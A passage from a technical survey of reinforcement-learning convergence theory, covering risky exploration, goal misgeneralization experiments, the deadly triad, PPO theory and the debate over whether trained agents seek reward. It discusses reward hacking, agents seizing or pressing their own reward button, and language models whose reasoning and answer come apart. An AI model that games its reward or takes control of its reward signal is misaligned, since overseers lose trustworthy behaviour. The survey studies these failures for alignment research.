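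*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this weaker standard is dangerous. It assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

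The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after a certain number of attempts. Another environment could match everything the agent has seen, but give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. In that environment the agent would fall short of the best available value forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying every course of action, as long as it keeps getting opportunities.
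2. If one of those courses of action has some minimum chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving goes to zero. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent survives 5,000 attempts with a probability of 0.7 percent.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that reach optimal value only on average over time. They regard incapacity as a serious loss for an advanced agent in the real world, since almost any capable agent could destroy itself. They note that the word "incapacity" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

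The theorem doesn't predict when the agent will come to harm, and it covers only agents that learn successfully in every computable environment. Practical algorithms have much weaker guarantees, but Q-learning's convergence theorem still requires similar exploration on a smaller scale, since the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always pays 0.5 and a second may start paying 1 at some unknown time, or never. A Bayesian agent starts with a 50 percent probability that the second action will never pay. If it tries that action at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability rises to 99 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is worth at most 0.46 on a scale where the first action is worth 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If the second action starts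 paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

Engineers can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, but the simulator has to model the dangers accurately. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 per step on a shortcut and 0.9 on its usual route. In reality, the shortcut has a 1 percent chance per step of destroying the robot, but the simulator omits this risk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worth 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality. The usual route is worth 90 in both, so the robot learns in the simulator to take the shortcut, even though the usual route is better in reality.

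Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple environment where mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

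This guarantee compares Mentee with its mentor, so Mentee may never discover a better strategy that the mentor would not try. For finite MDPs, Cohen and colleagues cite a stronger result by Kosoy, in which the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The agent's total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Both methods need a mentor who can explore without causing the disaster the designer wants to avoid.

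## If the reward is right in training, will the policy pursue the same goal in new situations?

Even when the training reward is exactly the intended reward, a policy with zero training regret can fail to pursue the intended goal in situations that training left out. This can happen without the change in transition probabilities described in the previous section.

### A corridor with a coin

Suppose a corridor has seven squares. The agent starts on square 4, sees its own position and the coin's, and tries to move one square left or right at each step. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. In training, the coin is always on square 7. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches it in three moves has a return of 0.9², or 0.81.

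| Coin's position | Return of "reach the coin" | Return of "go right" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square 7 (training) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Square 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Square 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Square 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

More training in the same corridor would not separate the two policies:

1. The coin starts on square 7 and stays there, so no policy ever visits a training state with the coin anywhere else.
2. Changing what a policy does in those other states therefore changes neither its visits nor its training return.
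3. Any policy that moves right from squares 4, 5 and 6 when the coin is on square 7 has zero training regret, whatever it does when the coin is elsewhere.

If the coin can be on any square except the starting one, the corridor has 36 states, and a policy with zero training regret must take a particular action in only three of them. That leaves 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, such deterministic policies, and only one in 512 of them reaches the coin wherever it is.

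The loss in new situations also has no upper limit. Suppose that in deployment the coin is on square 1 and the right end of the corridor holds a hazard that was absent in training and gives a reward of −L. "Go right" then has a return of −0.81 × L, so its regret is 0.81 × (1 + L). In the three-part shortfall, this whole loss is due to the change of environment.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorems. Training in this corridor never reaches most of the 36 states, so it doesn't meet the exploration condition of Q-learning's theorem for the full set. The theorem can hold for the six states with the coin on square 7, but its guarantee does not extend to the other 30. In a look-up table, the entries for those 30 states would keep their starting values. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so training on some states also changes its behaviour in others, in ways that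 the training reward does not determine.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this happening in agents controlled by neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and trained agents on 100,000 levels per game. The reward was correct in each game, but some feature of the levels changed between training and testing.

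| Game | What earns reward | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random place | Runs to the right end and generally ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually goes to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
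| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents kept their skills in the test levels. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, and the maze agents still found their way through unfamiliar mazes. In the game with keys, a shortage of keys had limited the reward during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, and fetching the useless ones only delayed the reward.

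An agent that runs right picks up many coins by accident, so raw scores are misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, while a simple program that always moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5 percent.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, a "critic" that estimates the value of each situation and an "actor" that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went through and continued right all 114 times it reached it. The actor and critic had learned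 different substitutes for the coin.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment while acting as though it were pursuing a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One averages over policies that pursue various goals, and the other averages over policies that follow fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of them, with no goal. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed policy. That probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

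Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers any learning system. It has three conditions in the new situation:

- The system is capable of the intended task, meaning that engineers could quickly tune it to do the task well.
- Its behaviour does not achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does achieve some other goal that was also consistent with its behaviour in training.

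One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering, which is consistent with the goal of asking at least one question first.

The capability condition also makes Shah and colleagues' definition narrower. Suppose the corridor agent goes right, and teaching it to go left would take as long as training a new agent. This would still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

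Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking in how the agent scores on its training reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored high, whereas the CoinRun agent scores low once the coin moves. A designer with a correct reward function can therefore detect goal misgeneralization by measuring that reward, but only if they test situations that expose it, such as levels where the coin has moved.

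Shah and colleagues compare competent pursuit of the wrong goal with plain incompetence in a 3D game. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode, and it loses reward for visiting them in the wrong order. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The researchers then changed the game in two ways:

- They flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, which in this game usually gives a score of about 0 or 1.
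- They replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it skilfully and collected penalty after penalty, doing far worse than a policy that moved at random. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties.

In the corridor with a hazard at the right end and the coin at the left, an agent that stands still never reaches the hazard, one that moves at random reaches it before the coin half of the time, and one that goes right reaches it every time. Incompetence can also be disastrous, for instance when an agent drives a car at high speed. But a competent agent can reach bad states that an incompetent one would be unlikely to reach by chance. Langosco and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as agents become more capable.

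### Which goal the agent learns

Different policies can fit the training reward equally well, so other factors must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, are a more frequent sign of progress than open chests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them in a second stage with another object. They then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, although training had not required them to choose consistently between such pairs. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object for each agent,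 and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues went for the yellow gem and ignored the familiar shape. A designer can't assume that the same feature will have the most influence in every setup. The order of training mattered too. Agents still favoured features of their first object after the second stage, even when those features had no part in the second task. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final choices substantially.

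Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history, with good accuracy even for types of training it had not been fitted to. This suggests researchers may be able to forecast which goal an agent will learn, at least in small mazes. The forecast would rely on evidence about how networks learn, because many goals give the same return in training.

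### Language models that learn to answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026), the first option in a multiple-choice test corresponds to the corridor's right end. The researchers turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train language models on them, with rewards for choosing the correct option and for using the required format. The correct option was always A in one version of the training data and varied in position in the other. All the models then took a test of 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

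| Model | Correct option in training | Test accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Varied | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Varied | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

Every reward in training was correct, so checking the labels one by one would not have revealed the problem. The larger Qwen2.5 models still kept high accuracy when the correct answer was always A in training, but size alone did not determine which models failed.

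Some of the affected models could still do the maths. In one case, the model's reasoning reached the answer 2, which was option D, but its final choice was A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a separate language model used as a judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66 percent of the test questions. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found it in 19 percent. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were close to zero for the same model trained with varied positions.

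The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after training with varied positions. The researchers call this test only indicative because it is small.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built the ambiguity into a small language model. They first trained it to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, on questions labelled "A" or "B". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model initially responded as each character about half of the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent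 on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

They also analyse a simplified model of training as a mixture of fixed policies, in which training changes only the weight of each policy. Gradient ascent changes the log-weight of each policy at a rate of

(its current weight) × (its training reward − the average training reward of the mixture)

up to a constant that is the same for all of them. Policies with less than the highest training reward eventually lose all their weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains faster, so its lead grows. In the corridor, this means that a network that starts with a slight tendency to "go right" would become more likely to do so, even though "reach the coin" earns exactly as much.

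The example from Barzdukas and colleagues proves that reinforcement learning with a correct reward can make a model worse at the same task under a different label. However, they designed the model to fail, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like their example.

### How varied training has to be

The obvious remedy is to include the missing situations in training. Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents miss the coin and run to the end much less often, and higher percentages reduced this behavior further. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

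Other games needed more variety. In the maze with cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents did better as the region grew, but kept relying on location until it was quite large.

A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a small share of varied levels may not be enough. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the substitute goal loses more than C in intended return there. In the other training levels, any policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy within ε of the best training return. If α is at most ε,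 that policy may pursue the substitute goal everywhere and lose more than β × C in deployment.

The proof only needs to bound the policy's regret in training. The policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average regret is at most α. Suppose the coin in the corridor is on square 1 in 1 percent of training episodes. "Go right" then has a training regret of 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081, so a sample-complexity guarantee with ε = 0.01 does not rule it out. If the coin is always on square 1 in deployment, the regret is 0.81, a hundred times larger.

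Exact convergence would solve this particular problem, because a policy with zero training regret must fetch the coin from square 1 if the coin is there in any positive share of episodes. But practical training stops short of the optimum. In small grid games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents given ordinary training kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1 percent in the third. Much longer training helped only slightly in the one game where the researchers tried it.

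Adding variety later in training may also fail to correct what a model has already learned. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned to choose A and trained them for 200 more steps with the correct answers in varied positions. Some recovered almost completely on maths, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A for about 84 percent of the general-knowledge questions. An engineer who measured only maths accuracy could wrongly conclude that a model had recovered.

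Designers also have to know what to vary during training. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that nobody can list them all in advance. Barzdukas and colleagues constructed a model whose behaviour depended on the year in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 didn't improve its answers for 2027.

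### Keeping several rewards in play

If several rewards fit the training data, an agent could keep track of more than one. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. The agent trained with the coin at the right end of each level. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. This produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

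The researchers tested two ways to use the candidate rewards. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximized their average. In the second, a person looked at an example image for each candidate and picked the correct reward, and the agent then trained on it.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Prudent | 65.4% |
| One choice by a person | 71.7% |

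The improvement is moderate. The agent needed access to levels with the coin in new places, so the experiment did not test situations that nobody foresaw. The method also works only if the intended reward is among the candidates. ACE is proprietary, and several of the researchers, including Armstrong, worked for the company that developed it, so an independent test would be useful.

Shah and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which the system asks a person whenever the policies that fit its training data disagree. In the corridor, it would ask as soon as the coin moved. In a complex environment, some policy that fits the data will disagree with the others in almost every situation, so the system would ask constantly. Weighting the policies by their probability avoids this, but then the system's behavior depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

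### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using minimax-regret training, in which an adversary picks the mixture of levels where the current policy has the highest expected regret, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. In the corridor, the adversary would respond to "go right" by putting the coin on square 3, where the policy loses 1.00. The agent can't lower its worst-case regret to zero without learning to reach the coin in every level in the set.

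The guarantee applies to a given set of levels. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected return is within ε of the best possible for every mixture of levels from that set. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level.
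3. Its average regret over any mixture of those levels is also at most ε.

It doesn't matter how rare a level was in the original training mixture, because the adversary can choose it at any frequency. If the agent can't observe everything relevant about the level, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the bound then has an extra term for the regret that even the best policy can't avoid.

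The guarantee covers only the set of levels the adversary can choose from. Suppose the adversary can place the coin only on squares 5, 6 and 7. "Go right" is optimal in all three levels, so it has zero worst-case regret and satisfies the guarantee, yet it never reaches a coin on square 1. The guarantee also requires a correct reward in every level of the set, including the strange ones that an adversary tends to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers' rewards may be wrong in those levels.

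Minimizing regret is different from maximizing the worst-case return, as the robust methods in the previous section do. If a wall makes the coin unreachable in one level, every policy has a return of zero there. All policies then have the same worst-case return, so maximizing it does not favor "reach the coin" over "go right". Regret in that level is also zero for all policies, so the adversary picks levels where the choice of policy affects the return.

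In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated the adversary with programs that keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The most capable version also made random edits to its levels and used the exact best return for each one. It avoided misgeneralization in all three games, even when as few as 1 in 100,000 of the original levels were distinguishing.

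If none of the original levels were distinguishing, the adversary could find some only if its edits could create them. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could work even with no distinguishing levels at the start.

Knowing the exact best return is also unrealistic for most tasks, so the researchers tested a version that estimates regret as the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the agent's recent average there. This estimate can be low even where the true regret is high. If the corridor agent always goes right, it has never earned anything with the coin on square 1, so the estimated regret is 0 − 0 = 0 and the adversary does not favor that level. In the researchers' game with keys and chests, high returns were hard to reach by chance when chests were scarce. The level-editing method with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training on randomly drawn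 levels.

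## Do these theorems apply to deep reinforcement learning at all?

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy, the value estimates or both. Most of the trained agents described so far work this way, so the theorems for finite tables don't cover them. Q-learning's theorem, for example, requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often.

Training a language model, for example, is far from this. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so training cannot try each one even once. The network has to generalize from the replies it does try, and training stops when the budget runs out.

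An algorithm may still work when a theorem's conditions fail, but in some small problems it demonstrably doesn't.

### A learner that moves away from the right answer

Q-learning updates each estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, a method called bootstrapping. When a neural network produces the estimates, they share weights, so updating one can also change the estimate inside the target.

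Suppose one room leads to a second room, and the second leads only back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both rooms have a value of zero. The learner has a single weight w. It estimates the first room's value as w and the second's as 2w, so w = 0 would be exactly right. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows:

1. An update in the first room moves the estimate w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This multiplies w by 1.08.
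2. An update in the second room moves the estimate 2w towards 1.8w. This multiplies w by 0.96.
3. An agent that walks through the rooms spends one step in the first and every later step in the second, so w shrinks to zero.
4. If the training data contain both rooms equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1.037. Starting from 1, w reaches 37 after 100 pairs and keeps growing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains such failures in the same way. Updating one state's value also changes the values of other states, and training on data from a different policy may not correct those changes often enough.

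Leemon Baird published the best-known example of divergence in 1995, and *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives a version with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of the remaining six at random. All rewards are zero, and the agent picks each action half the time, so it keeps trying every action in every state. The learner's 14 weights can represent any table of values for the 14 state-action pairs exactly. Q-learning still diverges, because the estimates share weights.

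The "deadly triad" is the combination of function approximation (shared weights instead of a table), bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three. When the data come from the policy being learned, a simple bootstrapping method with linear estimates does converge to a good approximation, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

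Baird's example rules out extending Q-learning's theorem to every learner with shared weights, but it doesn't show that deep Q-learning usually diverges. The 2018 study describes the known examples of divergence as typically contrived, and in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks converged stably on Baird's problem. Avoiding divergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) describes a case where learning settles at a point that can be arbitrarily poor if the weights cannot represent the true values exactly.

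### Policy gradients

Engineers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. In the simplest version, the softmax policy, each action has a score in each state, and a higher score means a higher probability. The gradient for a score is proportional to

(visits to the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action)

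where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy for the training reward. They assume a separate score for every state-action pair, exact gradients, a small enough step size, and a positive probability of starting training in each state. The last condition substitutes for exploration. Without it, a policy that never reaches a reward has a gradient of zero, however bad it is.

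Convergence can also be extremely slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems that meet all of these conditions and have at most three actions per state. The number of updates needed to get reasonably close to the optimum grows as the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). A variant called the natural policy gradient avoids this, because Agarwal and colleagues' bound guarantees that it gets within ε of the optimum in 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 updates. This bound also assumes a table and exact gradients. With a restricted class of policies, their bound has an extra term for approximation error, which more training doesn't remove.

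Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that takes several steps on each batch of data and limits how much each step can gain by changing the policy. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the theory of PPO as largely open. They prove a bound on the smallest gradient reached during training, assuming finitely many states and actions, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and advantage estimates with limited error.

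In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), Su, Liu and colleagues also analyse the critic, which learns to estimate values while the policy changes. They assume that the critic can represent the true values exactly and that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability. With a suitable schedule, their bound on the gradient falls in proportion to T^(−2/5) over T updates, so making the bound 100 times smaller takes 100,000 times as many updates. They state that their guarantees don't cover "unrestricted neural PPO".

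Both PPO results concern the size of the gradient, and a small gradient doesn't mean the policy is nearly optimal. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the agent must move along a chain of states to reach the reward. For a chain of 602 states, their result allows a policy that gives every action a reasonable probability and has a gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, but whose return is still about 75 below the optimum.

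### How often PPO finds the training optimum

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared theory with practice in 155 deterministic environments adapted from Atari games, Procgen levels and small grid worlds. Some had tens of millions of states. The researchers listed every state and computed the best possible return, which is rarely feasible for such benchmarks.

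PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 environments. Earlier sample-complexity bounds were poor predictors of which environments it would solve. A simpler and better predictor was whether the action that is best when followed by random play is also best when followed by optimal play. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it.

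Laidlaw and colleagues generalized the property into the "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play is enough to judge the options. They proved bounds for a simple algorithm that are exponential in the effective horizon instead of the full length of the episode. These bounds tracked PPO's performance better than earlier ones did, but they are not a guarantee for PPO. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires a complete table of the environment.

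A designer who uses deep reinforcement learning therefore usually has no guarantee of low regret, even on the training reward. The designer then also has to measure the loss against the training optimum, which is one part of the three-part shortfall.

### Does a trained agent aim at its reward?

Some arguments about AI risk assume that a sufficiently capable agent will try to maximize its reward signal, for example by seizing control of it. Alex Turner disputes this in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

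Turner considers whether convergence theorems show that training produces an agent that seeks reward. In value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of state values, a large reward anywhere eventually raises the values of all states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. But this result depends on covering every state, and real agents won't explore that widely because that would soon destroy them. They may also never try tampering with their reward, so Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to them.

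In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Suppose each piece of rubbish earns 1, and the robot could earn 10 per step by pressing the button itself. Under the conditions of Q-learning's theorem, the robot tries the button infinitely often and learns to press it forever. If it never tries the button, the theorem's guarantee for the training reward no longer applies and the robot has a training regret of 9 per step, but it keeps collecting rubbish, as its owner wants.

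Turner also claims that reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. The robot's thoughts about rubbish came before its rewards, so training reinforces those thoughts. If collecting rubbish and earning reward always coincide in training, selecting for one selects equally for the other. He therefore expects trained agents to care mainly about things that accompanied reward, and only secondarily about reward itself.

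In a reply in the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that learned policies are probably not purely optimizing anything. But he argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent would then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thinks incomplete exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion agree perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

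Suppose the person with the button makes mistakes in 5 percent of episodes, rewarding a closed lid instead of a full bin. A robot that always collects rubbish earns 0.95 per episode on average, and one that predicts what the person will reward earns 1. In the mixture model of training from the previous section, the predicting policy gradually gains nearly all the weight if it starts with some. Christiano's argument is about this pressure from imperfect rewards, while Turner's is about whether there is a reward-seeking policy to reinforce.

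Steve Byrnes, another commenter, suggested that an agent might come to want task completion early in training and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if the reward always differs slightly from every other target. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as regularization, could still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

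In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly, without planning in a learned model of the environment. An agent that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward does aim at reward, by design. Turner also writes in the essay that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model changes the argument.

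A reply post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, proposes a narrower claim, that current reinforcement-learning methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. The conditions of the convergence theorems fail in deep reinforcement learning, which supports this claim. It doesn't support the prediction that trained agents will not seek reward, because an agent can learn to seek reward even if no theorem guarantees that it will.

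### Errors that harm, errors that help

When training stops short of the optimum, the outcome depends on both the reward and the path training takes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study how errors in the training reward affect that path. They analyse a softmax policy that answers a single prompt, and classify errors by their effect on the growth of the intended reward.

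| Error in the training reward | Effect on the intended reward |
| --- | --- |
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output that is likely at the start gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall there |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless: the output loses probability anyway |
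| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre output that is likely at the start gets a low score | Useful: training avoids stalling there |

The useful errors follow from the gradient formula, in which an output's score grows at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a boat can finish fast for an intended reward of 1, finish slowly for 0.8, or crash in any of a hundred equally likely ways for −1. At the start, it finishes fast with probability 0.001 and slowly with probability 0.1.

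1. The average reward is −0.818, so finishing fast has an advantage of 1.818 and finishing slowly has an advantage of 1.618.
2. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give growth rates of 0.0018 and 0.16. The score for finishing slowly grows 89 times as fast, and the probability of finishing fast falls.
3. Once the boat almost always finishes slowly, the average reward is close to 0.8. Finishing fast now has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so its score barely grows.
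4. If the training reward for finishing slowly is −1 instead, that option has a negative advantage from the start. The probability of finishing fast then rises immediately.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in step 3 can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. In their simulations with the same three reward levels, the policy settles on the mediocre output and stays there longer when the best output is rarer at the start. The training reward in step 4 is wrong by 1.8 on a scale of width 2, so the uniform bound from an earlier section would give no guarantee. Even so, the boat learns to finish fast earlier in training than it would with the correct reward.

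The same mechanism can make an apparently safe reward harmful. Suppose the training reward gives 0.8 to one kind of crash that is likely at the start of training, and is correct otherwise. Finishing fast is the best policy under both rewards, so a convergence guarantee would carry over to the intended task. But a training run that stops early may end with a boat that crashes almost every time.

Training takes time to find a rare response that the reward model overrates, so the earlier warnings about such responses have less force early in training. Suppose the error has size 1 and the outputs' feature vectors have length at most 1. Shang and colleagues' bound then guarantees that the policy stays within 1 percent of the correctly trained one for one unit of training time if the affected outputs start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, the guarantee requires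 a starting probability below about 4 in 100 billion.

These theorems assume exact gradients and scores that are linear in fixed features, so Shang and colleagues also ran experiments on language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained four models with 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the intended reward. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the better response first. A version of this measure that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually better predicted how much the intended reward rose, but its correlation with the rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

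In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. One training reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model was much more likely to follow one of the instructions at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work well. However, the initial probabilities don't determine which reward works better. In some further tests with very unequal probabilities, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

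## What would a guarantee about the intended task have to state?

Some of the results in earlier sections do bound intended regret, and each of them adds assumptions that the standard theorems lack. A general theorem about the intended task would have this form:

For every intended reward r* and every environment in a class C, if the agent's data about r* arise in a specified way, then with high probability algorithm A produces a policy whose loss, measured by r* in that environment, is at most L.

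To complete it, someone has to supply four things:

- **A link from the observed data to the intended reward.** Examples are a limit on the error in the training reward, or a model of how people choose between trajectories.
- **A class of environments that contains the deployment.** If the real pump is outside the class, the theorem does not cover it.
- **An algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions.** Q-learning with a table can meet them, but a neural network trained on a fixed budget usually can't.
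- **A measure of loss that separates harmless from harmful shortfall.** This is a choice rather than a fact about the world, but without it the conclusion may not tell the designer whether to deploy the agent.

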